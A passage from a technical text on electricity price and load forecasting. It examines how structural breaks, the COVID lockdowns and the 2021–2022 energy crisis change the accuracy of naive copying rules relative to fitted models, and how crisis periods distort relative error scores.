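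## What happens to the rule when the pattern breaks?

Dropping a model because it was less accurate than others in a long test makes sense only if the future resembles the test period. The ranking can change after a structural break, which is a lasting change in how a series behaves. A seasonal naive forecast copies one past value, so it stops reflecting the old pattern as soon as that value comes from after the break. A model fitted to several years of data can take much longer to adjust.

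Four kinds of break matter most for electricity prices. The price level can jump, for example when gas becomes expensive, or climb steadily for weeks. Prices can become more volatile around the same average. The daily price pattern can also change, for example when new solar farms push down midday prices.

Write c(d, i) for the amount by which a break has changed the normal price in hour i by day d. A rule that copies the price from ℓ days earlier includes whatever had changed by then, so the break adds

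c(d, i) − c(d − ℓ, i)

to its error, with ℓ = 1 for the daily rule and ℓ = 7 for the weekly rule. A rise in volatility leaves the normal price alone but increases V, the variance of the deviations from it.

| Break | Effect on the daily rule | Effect on the weekly rule |
|---|---|---|
| Level jumps by J | Misses by J for one day | Misses by J for seven days |
| Level climbs by g a day | Lags by g every day | Lags by 7g every day |
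| V becomes q times as large, with the same correlations | Squared error becomes q times as large | Squared error becomes q times as large |
| Normal price in hour i changes by u(i) | Misses by u(i) for one day | Misses by u(i) for seven days |

### A jump in level, day by day

Suppose day-ahead prices jump by 100 euros on a Wednesday and stay there, and nothing else changes. The table shows how far each forecast is below the actual price. The last column is for a fitted model that weights yesterday's price at 0.7 and the average from before the jump at 0.3.

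| Day | Daily rule | Weekly rule | Hybrid rule | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Thursday | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Friday | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Saturday | 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Sunday | 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Monday | 0 | 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Tuesday | 0 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
| Next Wednesday | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The hybrid rule still copies last week's prices for Saturday, Sunday and Monday, so a jump on any day from Tuesday to Friday makes it miss on four days, and a jump on a Saturday, Sunday or Monday makes it miss on three. For load, a daily rule that has to go back 48 hours misses on two days.

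The fitted model does much better than the weekly rule in the first week, but it stays 30 euros too low until someone re-estimates it. By the 21st day, its total error has reached 700 euros, the same as the weekly rule's. A two-year average of the same weekdays, like the one Ziel and Weron used as a benchmark, would still be 75 euros too low after six months.

### When copying overtakes a fitted model

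Real prices also vary around their normal level, which is the reason for pulling forecasts towards an average in the first place. In a stable market, a model that gives the last deviation its best weight, r, has a squared error of V(1 − r²), against 2V(1 − r) for the daily rule. From the second day after a jump, the outdated average adds (1 − r)²J² to the model's squared error and nothing to the rule's. The rule is then more accurate if

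V(1 − r²) + (1 − r)²J² > 2V(1 − r)

For any correlation r below 1, this simplifies to J² > V, so copying is more accurate if the jump is larger than the standard deviation of ordinary price deviations. If that standard deviation is 20 euros, a lasting jump of more than 20 euros is enough. With r at 0.7 and a jump of 100 euros, the root-mean-square error is 15.5 euros for the daily rule and 33.2 euros for the model.

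Over a year with one such jump, the model still has a lower total squared error than the daily rule if the forecaster corrects the model within about 14 days. On an ordinary day in this example, the model's squared error is 36 lower than the rule's, which adds up to 13,140 over a year. The jump adds 900 a day to the model's squared error until the forecaster corrects it.

Economists developed this argument for forecasts of whole economies, where they call a lasting change in an average a location shift. Clements and Hendry (1996), in *Intercept Corrections and Structural Change*, compared two kinds of model. An equilibrium-correction model pulls its forecasts towards a long-run relationship estimated from past data, while a model in differences starts from the latest values and forecasts only their changes. If the shift happens after the forecast is made, both are wrong by the same amount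 on average. If it happened before the forecast and left the growth rate unchanged, the equilibrium-correction model's forecasts stay biased, while those from the model in differences have no bias.

Models of the first kind had usually been called "error correction" models. Clements and Hendry avoided the name because such a model may correct towards an equilibrium that no longer exists. They cite Mizon's 1995 study of British wages, prices and unemployment as an example. Models fitted to data up to the second quarter of 1979, when Margaret Thatcher came to power, were used to forecast the 1980s. Those with long-run relationships tended to fail badly, and only a model in differences forecast satisfactorily.

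Hendry (2005), in *Robustifying Forecasts from Equilibrium-correction Systems*, gives an example based on British demand for money. A forecasting model closes a tenth of the gap between money holdings and their equilibrium in each period, and the equilibrium then shifts by 50%. The model's one-period forecasts are off by 5%, more than three times its usual error, and they stay that far off until someone changes the model. A rule that repeats the latest growth rate also misses by 5% at first, but by only 0.5% one period later.

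Hendry's rule copies a growth rate and a seasonal naive forecast copies a level, but both recover after a break because neither uses an old average. Hendry describes the extra noise in such forecasts as an insurance cost. This insurance is probably less worthwhile for high-frequency data, because a given number of breaks per year affects a smaller share of the forecasts.

### Spikes that look like jumps

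The drawback of this quick recovery is that a one-day spike of 100 euros makes the daily rule wrong twice, first 100 euros too low and then 100 euros too high, as with the one-day outage described earlier. The weekly rule is also wrong twice, but its second error comes a week after the spike. The hybrid rule is wrong on one to three days, depending on the weekday of the spike, as it is with holidays.

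The fitted model also misses the spike, but its forecast for the next day is only 70 euros too high. Its total squared error over the two days is 14,900, compared with 20,000 for the daily rule and 10,000 for the long-run average. The model's forecasts are pulled towards the average, which reduces its error after a spike but increases it after a jump.

On the evening of the first high price, a forecaster may be unable to tell a brief spike from a lasting jump. If 70% of 100-euro rises last and the others vanish the next day, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 70 euros above the old level, which is what the model predicts. A second high price a day later makes a lasting jump much more likely, but a model with fixed weights still predicts only 70 euros above the old level.

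A simple compromise is to forecast the median of the last three days' prices for the same hour. One spike among three values doesn't move the median, so the forecast is wrong only on the day of the spike. When prices jump and stay high, the forecast is wrong for the first two days, because the median doesn't move until two of the three prices are high.

| Forecast | Days missed after a lasting jump | Days missed after a one-day spike |
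|---|---|---|
| Daily rule | 1 | 2 |
| Weekly rule | 7 | 2 |
| Median of the last three days | 2 | 1 |

If spikes and jumps are the same size, the median beats the daily rule when spikes are more common than jumps. This ignores weekends, which the median handles no better than the daily rule. Errors in the data cause a similar problem, since a copying rule repeats wrongly recorded values. Castle, Clements and Hendry (2015), in *Robust approaches to forecasting*, work out the bias and variance of several robust forecasts after one-off shocks, measurement errors and location shifts.

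### A steady climb

If prices climb by 2 euros a day, the daily rule's forecast is always 2 euros too low and the weekly rule's is always 14 euros too low. The hybrid rule switches between the two and is 7.1 euros too low on average. The climb adds 4 to the daily rule's squared error and 196 to the weekly rule's.

The fitted model with the old average does worse the longer the climb lasts. After n days of rising by g a day, its forecast is 0.3ng + 0.7g too low. If g is 2 euros, the forecast is 14 euros too low after three weeks, the same error as the weekly rule, and 19.4 euros too low after 30 days.

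A forecaster can remove the weekly rule's lag by adding the difference between the average price of the last seven days and the average of the seven days before. During a steady climb, this difference is exactly 7g. But when the climb stops, the two averages take two weeks to become equal, and the forecasts are too high in the meantime.

*Foundation or Formula?* shows that extrapolating a rise can help or hurt, using artificial series that climb along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling. When the methods had 48 observations and the curve kept rising over the 12 steps they forecast, the plain naive forecast had a MASE of 4.24, against 0.75 for TimesFM-3. In another test, the series had already levelled off after 200 observations, and the methods forecast the next 48 steps. The plain naive forecast had a MASE of 1.11, against 2.51 for ARIMA and 8.37 for TimesFM-3, which wrongly predicted a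 fall.

### More volatile prices and a new daily shape

When every deviation from the normal price doubles, the errors of the daily rule, the long-run average and the best blend of the two also double. Their ranking and their MAEs relative to one another don't change. But a range built from past errors becomes too narrow. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range that used to contain 90% of prices now contains only about 59%.

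The ranking does change if the extra volatility comes from causes that last only a day. Suppose V is 400 with a day-to-day correlation of 0.9, and the break adds another 400 that is uncorrelated from one day to the next. V is now 800 and the correlation falls to 0.45. The daily rule's squared error rises from 80 to 880, while the long-run average's rises from 400 to 800. The best weight on yesterday's deviation halves, so the forecast should be pulled more towards the average after this kind of break, whereas it should be pulled less after a jump in level.

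A change in the daily shape works like a separate jump in each hour. If solar power lowers the price at hour 13 by 30 euros and evening demand raises it by 30 at hour 19, the daily rule gets both hours wrong on the first day and right on the second. Each hour needs its own correction because the two errors cancel out in the day's average, and a forecaster who watches only that average could miss the change.

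A lasting change in the weekly shape causes more errors under the daily rule than under the weekly rule. Suppose weekend prices fall by 30 euros relative to the rest of the week. The weekly rule misses the drop only on the first Saturday and Sunday. The daily rule makes an extra error every Saturday and every Monday for as long as the new pattern lasts.

Another set of artificial series in *Foundation or Formula?* has a monthly pattern that drifts from year to year. Theta, a standard statistical method, estimated a single fixed pattern from the whole history, so its error grew with more data, from a MASE of 1.94 with 48 months to 4.16 with 200. The seasonal naive forecast copied the latest year and stayed between 1.00 and 1.06. With 200 months, ARIMA, which can model the change from one year to the next, did better than both, at 0.89.

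### How models can adapt

The obvious remedy is to re-estimate the model often. Suppose that every day a forecaster refits the model from the calendar example by regressing today's price on yesterday's. V is 400 and the true correlation is 0.7. The table shows roughly what happens after the 100-euro jump with training windows of one year and eight weeks.

| Days of data since the jump | Weight on yesterday, 365-day window | Forecast too low by | Weight on yesterday, 56-day window | Forecast too low by |
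|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.79 | 21 | 0.90 | 7 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 15 | 0.93 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 10 | 0.93 | 2 |

The weight on yesterday's price rises because the window now contains two price levels, and yesterday's price shows which one applies. The model gradually turns into the daily rule. Hendry makes the same point about equilibrium-correction models, where updating the estimates after a shift drives the pull towards equilibrium to zero and leaves a model in differences.

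Short estimation windows adapt faster, but they leave fewer observations for each coefficient. By the approximation used earlier, estimating ten coefficients from 365 days of data adds about 3% to the unpredictable part of the squared error, while using 56 days adds about 18%. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, recommends shorter or more flexible estimation windows as one way to make equilibrium-correction forecasts more robust.

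Another remedy, described in *Seeing into the Future*, is an intercept correction. It leaves the coefficients alone and adds a recent forecast error to the model's constant term to put the forecast "back on track". In the calendar example, the model's error on Thursday is 30 euros, so adding 30 to Friday's forecast removes the bias. But the correction has the same weakness as the daily rule. On Wednesday evening the latest error is 100, so adding it to Thursday's forecast, which would have been 30 too low, makes that forecast 70 too high.

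Intercept corrections are noisy as well. If the model's ordinary errors are unrelated from day to day, adding the last one doubles the error variance from 204 to 408 in this example, far above the daily rule's 240. Adding the average of the last ten errors gives about 224, but the forecaster has to wait until all ten come from after the first day of the jump. Clements and Hendry found the same trade-off between less bias and more variance. According to *postshock* (2026), which describes forecasting software for use after sudden shocks, Chevillon later showed that the best choice depends on the horizon, the sample size and the timing of the shift.

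A third option is to forecast the change from yesterday and add it to yesterday's price. Like the daily rule, this method doesn't use the old level. If deviations fade steadily with r at 0.7, the best forecast of the next change is −0.15 times the last one. After the jump, this forecast is 100 euros too low on Wednesday, 15 euros too low on Thursday and correct from Friday on.

This model also loses most of the benefit of fitting. In a stable market, it reduces the daily rule's squared error by only about 2%, compared with 15% for the model with an average. Adding covariates, such as the difference between tomorrow's forecast wind output and today's, can restore some of the advantage. Hendry likewise recommends differencing a fitted model after estimation rather than repeating the latest growth rate, because the fitted model keeps useful information about how the variables affect each other.

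Forecasters can also combine several models. The plain average of the daily rule and the fitted model is 15 euros too low after the jump, instead of 30. In *Pooling of forecasts*, Hendry and Clements (2004) show that combining is likely to help when location shifts affect models differently, and that a plain average may then be more accurate than one with estimated weights.

Online weighting updates the weights after every forecast. Suppose each forecast's weight is inversely proportional to its mean squared error over the last seven days. Before the jump, the daily rule has a weight of about 46%. A week after the jump, its weight is only 59%, because both forecasts missed by 100 euros on the first day, which hides most of the difference between them. The next day, when that first day drops out of the window, the weight rises to 82% and the combined forecast is about 5 euros too low.

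Many online methods avoid this delay by making each weight proportional to exp(−η × total past loss), where η sets how fast the weights react. The relative weights of two forecasts then depend only on the difference between their losses, so a miss they share cancels out. Bernstein online aggregation, which Ziel used in the load competition, is one of these methods.

Some models track the level directly. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024), in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, forecast load up to a year ahead in 24 European countries. Financial crises, new technology and migration can change the level of load permanently, so their model includes a slowly changing level and assumes that its latest trend will persist. This works for a lasting change, but it helped less in many countries during the first Covid-19 lockdowns, when information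 about the lockdowns improved the forecasts.

### Simulated breaks

Sprangers and colleagues tested how quickly standard methods recover by adding a single jump to artificial monthly series. The jump was three times the series' typical standard deviation, and each method forecast the last 18 months. The series were otherwise identical with and without the jump, so any difference in error came from the jump. The table shows MASE scores, all scaled by the series without a jump.

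| When the level jumped | Seasonal naive | AutoETS | NHITS network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jump | 1.012 | 0.807 | 0.716 |
| 36 months before the forecast period | 1.012 | 0.877 | 0.730 |
| 18 months before | 1.012 | 0.885 | 1.050 |
| 6 months before | 2.152 | 0.957 | 2.109 |
| 1 month before | 2.632 | 2.248 | 2.619 |
| 6 months into the forecast period | 2.152 | 2.087 | 2.049 |

A jump more than a year old has no effect on the seasonal naive forecast, but a recent one makes it much less accurate. If the jump came six months before the forecast period, half of the 12 copied months are out of date. An 18-month forecast uses those six months twice, so 12 of its 18 values miss the jump. If the jump came one month before, 17 of them do.

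Six months after the jump, AutoETS, the automatically chosen exponential smoothing model, had less than half the seasonal naive forecast's error because it had already updated its level. A seasonal naive forecast recovers quickly only if its cycle is short. With a yearly cycle, a fitted model that updates its level every month can recover much sooner. The network used only the last 18 months, so older jumps barely affected it, but it had trouble when those months included both the old and new levels.

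The plain naive forecast repeats the latest value, so it adjusts to a new level after one observation, without waiting a year. *Foundation or Formula?* tested it on non-seasonal series whose level jumped by ten times the standard deviation of the noise, 70% of the way through the history. The table shows the MASE over the next 12 steps.

| Observations in the history | Plain naive | Theta | AutoETS | ARIMA | TimesFM-3 |
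|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.801 | 1.327 | 0.766 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| 48 | 0.947 | 1.115 | 0.869 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| 96 | 1.006 | 0.963 | 0.905 | 0.920 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 0.844 |

With 24 observations, about seven of them from after the jump, the plain naive forecast was 40% more accurate than Theta and roughly level with ARIMA and TimesFM-3. With longer histories, the best method beat it by 12 to 14%. Those histories included at least 14 observations at the new level, enough for the models to average out some of the noise that the naive forecast copies. The simulation doesn't include forecasts made one or two steps after the jump, when the naive forecast should have its largest advantage over a model still influenced by data from the old level.

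The jump affected the forecast ranges for longer. Ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes contained 97% or more for every classical method, because the methods overestimated the ordinary noise after the jump. TimesFM-3's ranges were about half as wide and contained 83 to 89% of outcomes.

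## What did the pandemic and the energy crisis do to the benchmark?

During the energy crisis, the weekly rule became so inaccurate on German electricity prices that models scored better against it in 2022 than in 2023, even though their own errors were about twice as large in 2022. In Ireland, the best models' scores against the daily rule got worse during the crisis, though not in every quarter. The 2020 lockdowns lowered electricity use and made the days of the week more alike, which probably made the daily rule harder to beat.

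### French load during the first lockdown

France closed non-essential businesses and ordered people to stay at home from midday on 17 March 2020. Load fell, and its daily shape moved towards that of a normal Saturday, according to *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020). The same happened in Italy, which locked down about a week earlier.

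Obst and colleagues work for EDF, France's main electricity supplier, which forecasts load with generalised additive models (GAMs). A GAM adds up the separate effects of inputs such as temperature and the time of year, and each effect can follow a curve. Their model also used the load from one day and one week earlier, the values that the daily and weekly rules copy. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. The table shows mean absolute percentage errors over the next nine months.

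| Forecast | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 4.10% | 5.44% | 5.59% |
| GAM | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| GAM with a Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| GAM with a Kalman filter and a break | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Weighted combination of 12 forecasts | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The GAM's error more than tripled in the first month because the model kept forecasting too much load, even though yesterday's load was one of its inputs. It had learned how much load rises from Sunday to Monday when offices reopen, but in lockdown they stayed shut. When Obst and colleagues adjusted the model to the lockdown data, only the coefficients on past load changed much. The weight on Sunday's load in Monday's forecast fell, and the weight on Friday's load in Saturday's forecast rose.

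A Kalman filter makes such adjustments after each new observation, treating the model's coefficients as quantities that drift. In the version with a break, Obst and colleagues set the filter to allow for a large change on the first day of lockdown, so it revised the coefficients much faster from then on. This removed about three fifths of the rise in the GAM's error in the first month. By the second period, the weighted combination was almost as accurate as the GAM had been before the lockdown.

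They also used data from Italy, which locked down before France. They measured how the lockdown had changed the coefficients of an Italian model, scaled the changes to the size of French load and applied them to the French model from the first day. Over the first two days, this forecast had a root-mean-square error of 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the ordinary GAM. But Italian load recovered faster than French load, and by the second period the forecast with the Italian correction had an error of 6.09%, almost twice the GAM's.

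The weighted combination shows how a less accurate model can improve an average, as argued earlier. It included a forecast that treated every day as a Saturday. This forecast was worse than the GAM in every period, and its error in the first month was 6.09%, but removing it would have raised the combination's error from 2.54% to 3.01%. The Saturday forecast was too low while the others were too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

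All these errors are probably a little lower than a forecaster could have achieved at the time, because Obst and colleagues used observed temperatures instead of temperature forecasts.

### Why a lockdown may favour the daily rule

Obst and colleagues don't report the error of a seasonal naive forecast. The nearest substitute in their results is the ARIMA model, which used only past load. The GAM lost most of its advantage over ARIMA in the first month of lockdown, then regained part of it. Its error was about a third of ARIMA's before the lockdown, 89% in the first month, and 56% in the second period.

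The daily rule would probably have done well once the lockdown was under way. As an invented example, suppose average load, in gigawatts, changes as follows.

| | Working day | Saturday | Sunday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 | 53 | 49 |
| Lockdown | 50 | 48 | 45 |

In a normal week, the daily rule misses by 7 on Saturday, 4 on Sunday and 11 on Monday. In lockdown, it misses by 2, 3 and 5 on those days, so the total of these regular errors falls by more than half. It also misses by 10 once, on the first day of lockdown.

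A lockdown can raise a model's rMAE by making the model worse and the naive forecast better. If the model's error triples while the daily rule's error halves, the rMAE becomes six times as large. Real load would not fit this example as neatly, because French load kept falling during the first few weeks and a day-ahead forecaster has to copy the load from two days earlier for part of the day.

### After the lockdowns

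Load didn't simply return to normal when governments lifted the restrictions. Ziel entered a competition to forecast a city's load that was designed around this problem. It ran for 30 days from 18 January 2021, when the city's load in the busiest hours was still below its level in previous years. Forecasters had to decide how much to trust pre-pandemic data, which showed the usual yearly cycle but the wrong level of demand.

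Ziel fitted each type of model to eight lengths of history, from 28 days to about three years, then searched for the set of forecasts that worked best together on recent data. For 1 February 2021, the selected set combined forecasts from five models: two regressions fitted to about three years of data, one regression fitted to only 76 days, a GAM fitted to about seven months, and an exponential smoothing model. On the data used for the selection, the combination's error was about 10% lower than the best single model's. Neural networks and LightGBM models didn't improve the combination.

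The pandemic also changed the effect of holidays on load. A public holiday on 11 December lowered load less in 2020 than in earlier years. Ziel therefore scaled the holiday effect by the difference between high and low load over the previous week. A seasonal naive forecast can't make this correction, but it also doesn't rely on a holiday effect estimated from earlier years.

Ziel finished third, and the organisers' test found no significant difference among the top three. As with the French results, there is no naive score to compare with the winning method's, so it isn't clear how much of that method's accuracy a forecaster could have achieved by copying recent load.

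### Why European power prices rose

In a day-ahead auction, the most expensive power station needed to meet demand sets the price for every station, and in Europe that station often burns gas. After the pandemic, demand for energy recovered faster than supply, which pushed up the price of gas during 2021. Permits to emit carbon dioxide also became more expensive. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and the sanctions that followed added to these increases, and German power prices peaked around August 2022.

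Suppose a gas-fired station turns half of its fuel's energy into electricity, so each megawatt-hour of electricity needs two of gas. Gas averaged 24.5 euros per megawatt-hour between October 2018 and mid-January 2022, so the fuel for a megawatt-hour of electricity cost 49 euros. At the highest gas price of the next three years, 310.5 euros, the same fuel cost 621 euros.

Forecasts began to fail before the war in Ukraine. Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024), in *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, fitted forecasting models to weekday prices from before 2020 and looked for a lasting rise in the squared forecast errors. They dated the break to 28 July 2021 in the Netherlands, 22 September in Germany and Denmark, 5 October in France and 26 November in Norway. Only two of five American price series had a clear break in 2021.

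The test uses models without refitting them, since refitting would blur the break. It therefore shows when old coefficients stopped working well, and a forecaster who refitted every day would have been less affected. Squared errors can also rise because prices have become more volatile, and Kreye and Sibbertsen point out that the best forecast may not change in that case. A break in accuracy is a reason to check a model, for example by comparing it with a naive forecast over the same weeks.

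### Larger errors and better scores in Germany

Ben Amor and Ziel (2025), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting*, tested 12 models on German day-ahead prices from January 2022 to January 2025. Their best model adds together a linear regression, a Kalman filter and a recurrent neural network, which processes data in time order. They also ran the LASSO regression and the neural network of Lago and colleagues, with fuel and carbon prices as extra inputs.

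Over the three years, the weekly rule had the largest root-mean-square error, at 78.083 euros, compared with 28.429 for the best model. The table shows the results for each test year, which starts in mid-January.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly rule, MAE | 85.65 | 33.19 | 32.82 |
| Best model, MAE | 27.14 | 12.98 | 12.76 |
| LASSO regression, MAE | 34.64 | 17.66 | 16.83 |
| Best model, rMAE | 0.317 | 0.391 | 0.389 |
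| LASSO regression, rMAE | 0.406 | 0.532 | 0.513 |

All 12 models had much larger errors in the crisis year of 2022 than in 2023, but they also had a better rMAE. The best model's MAE was 2.09 times as large in 2022 as in 2023, while the weekly rule's was 2.58 times as large. Because rMAE divides the model's MAE by the weekly rule's, the best model's rMAE was 19% lower in 2022 (2.09 / 2.58 = 0.81).

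Suppose a company trades 10,000 megawatt-hours a year and loses one euro per megawatt-hour for every euro of forecast error. With the best model, it would have lost about 271,000 euros in 2022 and 130,000 in 2023. Judged by rMAE alone, 2022 would have looked like the better year.

The improved score contains some information. The model's error was lower than that of copying last week's prices by 58.5 euros per megawatt-hour in 2022 and by 20.2 in 2023. If the weekly rule was the company's only alternative, the model was worth far more during the crisis. But a sensible trader in 2022 would at least have tried copying yesterday's prices.

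### Why the weekly rule suffered more

The rMAE fell because much of the extra price movement could be predicted by the models but not by repeating last week's price. It would have stayed the same if the crisis had only scaled up every price movement.

One source was the level of prices, because a week-old power price is out of date when gas prices rise or fall quickly. The models used prices from the previous day, and Ben Amor and Ziel also gave them fuel prices from two days before delivery. In their regression, gas had a much larger effect on the forecast in 2022 than in later years. Adding fuel and carbon prices lowered the LASSO regression's MAE by 7% in 2022, 3% in 2023 and 1% in 2024, but the neural network from Lago and colleagues gained most in 2023 and nothing in 2024.

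Expensive gas probably also made the naive forecast's errors larger when the wind changed. Suppose gas sets the price in calm hours and cheaper sources set it at 30 euros in windy ones. If power from gas costs 100 euros, copying a calm hour's price for a windy hour gives an error of 70 euros. If it costs 400, the error is 370. A model with a good wind forecast avoids most of the error in both cases, so its advantage in euros grows with the price of gas.

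### Other ways of scaling have the same problem

Ben Amor and Ziel also divided the root-mean-square error by the average price. The best model's error was 16% of the average price in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 33% in 2024. The crisis year, 2022, again looks best, this time because prices were so high.

The rise in 2024 is partly due to lower prices, but some errors did get worse. Between 2023 and 2024, the model's MAE fell by 2% while its root-mean-square error rose by 36%, so it made more very large errors. The weekly rule's root-mean-square error rose by only 17%. Relative to the weekly rule, the model therefore got worse by root-mean-square error but not by MAE.

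MASE can be even more misleading, because its denominator comes from an earlier period. If a researcher scaled each year's error by the weekly rule's MAE from the year before, the best model would score 0.15 in 2023 and 0.38 in 2024, even though its MAE was almost the same in both years. The weekly rule would score 0.39 in 2023, which would look like a 61% improvement on copying last week.

The best model's rMAE over all three years was 0.349, which makes it look more accurate relative to the weekly rule than it was in either of the calmer years. The overall figure weights each year by the weekly rule's error, so 2022 gets 56% of the weight. Weighting the years equally would raise the score to 0.366, and a buyer who expects prices like those of 2023 or 2024 should expect about 0.39.

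The crisis can also determine which model has the lowest error. A plain average of forecasts from the regression and the recurrent network had a slightly lower MAE than the best model in 2024. Over all three years, its MAE was higher by less than one cent, mostly because of 2022. Ben Amor and Ziel found no significant difference between the two.

### Ireland, where most models lost to copying yesterday

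In *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market*, Harkin and Liu (2024) compared 11 models on Irish prices in each quarter from the start of 2020 to September 2022. They trained each model on about six months, one year or two years of data before the quarter, and scored it against the daily rule. They don't list the daily rule's error, but you can calculate it by dividing a model's MAE by its rMAE.

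| Quarter | Best model's MAE | Best model's rMAE | Daily rule's MAE (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first | 7.50 | 0.61 | 12.3 |
| 2021, third | 17.76 | 0.75 | 23.7 |
| 2021, fourth | 28.28 | 0.65 | 43.5 |
| 2022, first | 35.13 | 0.62 | 56.7 |
| 2022, second | 37.72 | 0.95 | 39.7 |
| 2022, third | 37.15 | 0.79 | 47.0 |

From the first row to the last, the best model's MAE grew about fivefold, while its rMAE rose by only 30%. Harkin and Liu take this as a sign that the models were more accurate than the MAE alone suggests. This reading is fair, since the naive error had almost quadrupled and the market had become much harder to forecast by any method.

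The German paradox also appears here, over a shorter period. Between the third quarter of 2021 and the first quarter of 2022, the best MAE doubled while the best rMAE improved from 0.75 to 0.62. In the next quarter, rMAE jumped to 0.95, mostly because the daily rule's error fell by 30%. The model's MAE rose by just 7%. If the daily rule's error had stayed at 56.7 euros, the rMAE would have been 0.67.

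In the third quarter of 2022, only three of the 33 combinations of model and training period beat the daily rule. The two best were linear models trained on the latest six months, with an rMAE of 0.79. One of these was a neural network with a single linear neuron, which is equivalent to a linear regression. Compared with the daily rule, a convolutional network trained on two years of data had more than three times the error, and a random forest trained on six months had more than twice the error.

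A random forest forecasts by averaging past prices from similar situations, so it can't forecast a price higher than any in its training data. A linear model can forecast higher prices because it adds a fixed amount for each extra euro in yesterday's price or the price of gas. This probably explains some of the difference. But another method based on decision trees was the best model in the second quarter of 2022.

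These results probably overstate the models' accuracy. The inputs included measured demand and wind output for the hour being forecast, which no bidder could have known. Harkin and Liu also chose the inputs and settings by testing them on 2022 prices, and the table shows the best model for each quarter. But they trained each model once and didn't update it for three months, while the German models were updated with new prices every day. In a fast-moving market, that alone could explain many of the cases where the daily rule beat Harkin and Liu's models.

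### Before, during and after the crisis

El Mahtout and Ziel (2026), in *Electricity Price Forecasting*, split German results at the start and end of the crisis instead of by calendar year. Their own model combines a linear regression with a small neural network, and they averaged ten versions of it with weights that changed daily. The table shows MAEs for the crisis, which runs from September 2021 to mid-January 2023, and for about seven months before it and a year after it.

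| Model | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined regression and network | 5.94 | 24.31 | 11.51 |
| Neural network of Lago and colleagues | 6.56 | 29.76 | 17.73 |
| LASSO regression | 7.88 | 32.54 | 17.01 |

Each model's error at least quadrupled during the crisis. The comparison includes neither a naive forecast nor rMAE, so it cannot show whether the models became more or less accurate relative to copying past values. El Mahtout and Ziel do show that their model was more accurate than the other two in all three periods.

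The neural network's error was 17% below the regression's before the crisis and 9% below it during the crisis, but 4% above it afterwards. Both models were trained on the latest year of prices, so for most of 2023 their training data still included the crisis. The network may have fitted those outdated conditions more closely than the regression did.

The combined model adapts by adjusting the previous day's coefficients to fit a window of recent days. A very short window can greatly increase the error. In a separate test on 2023 and 2024, a single version of the model had an MAE of 12.39, but this rose to about 27 when the model learned from only the latest day. It treated every unusual day as a lasting change, as the daily rule does after a price spike.

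Crisis data can also distort the choice of a model's settings. Ben Amor and Ziel chose their model's settings once using only the crisis year and once using a two-year period that also included calmer months. Over the next two years, the settings from the crisis year gave an MAE of 13.82, compared with 13.01 for those from the two-year period.

### How to report results that include a crisis

The most useful table gives the MAE of both the model and the naive forecast for each period, as Ben Amor and Ziel do. Harkin and Liu needed only one more column to do the same. With both errors, readers can calculate the ratio and see which error changed. The ratio alone doesn't show whether the model got better or the benchmark got worse.

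A long climb in prices hurts the weekly rule much more than the daily rule, so one naive rule isn't enough as a benchmark. Suppose a model's MAE rises from 8 euros in a calm quarter to 20 in a crisis quarter, while the daily rule's rises from 16 to 36 and the weekly rule's from 20 to 60. The model's rMAE worsens from 0.50 to 0.56 against the daily rule but improves from 0.40 to 0.33 against the weekly rule. The German and Irish studies used different rules, which may partly explain why their scores moved in different directions.

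It is also risky to assume which rule is harder to beat. El Mahtout and Ziel scored their models against the hybrid rule for January 2023 to January 2025, and their figures imply that its MAE in Germany was about 36.5 euros. In Ben Amor and Ziel's results for almost the same two years, the weekly rule's MAE averaged 33.0. Ziel and Weron found the opposite order on older prices. Differences in the data or the code might explain the reversal, and a study that reported both rules on the same prices would settle the question.

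Researchers should fix the periods before they see the errors, since they could otherwise draw the boundaries wherever their model looks best. Quarters or calendar years leave little room for this, but they can split a crisis across two periods. Researchers can instead choose a date that other evidence supports. For example, El Mahtout and Ziel chose a September 2021 start for the German crisis, only three weeks before the break that Kreye and Sibbertsen estimated from a different set of forecasts.
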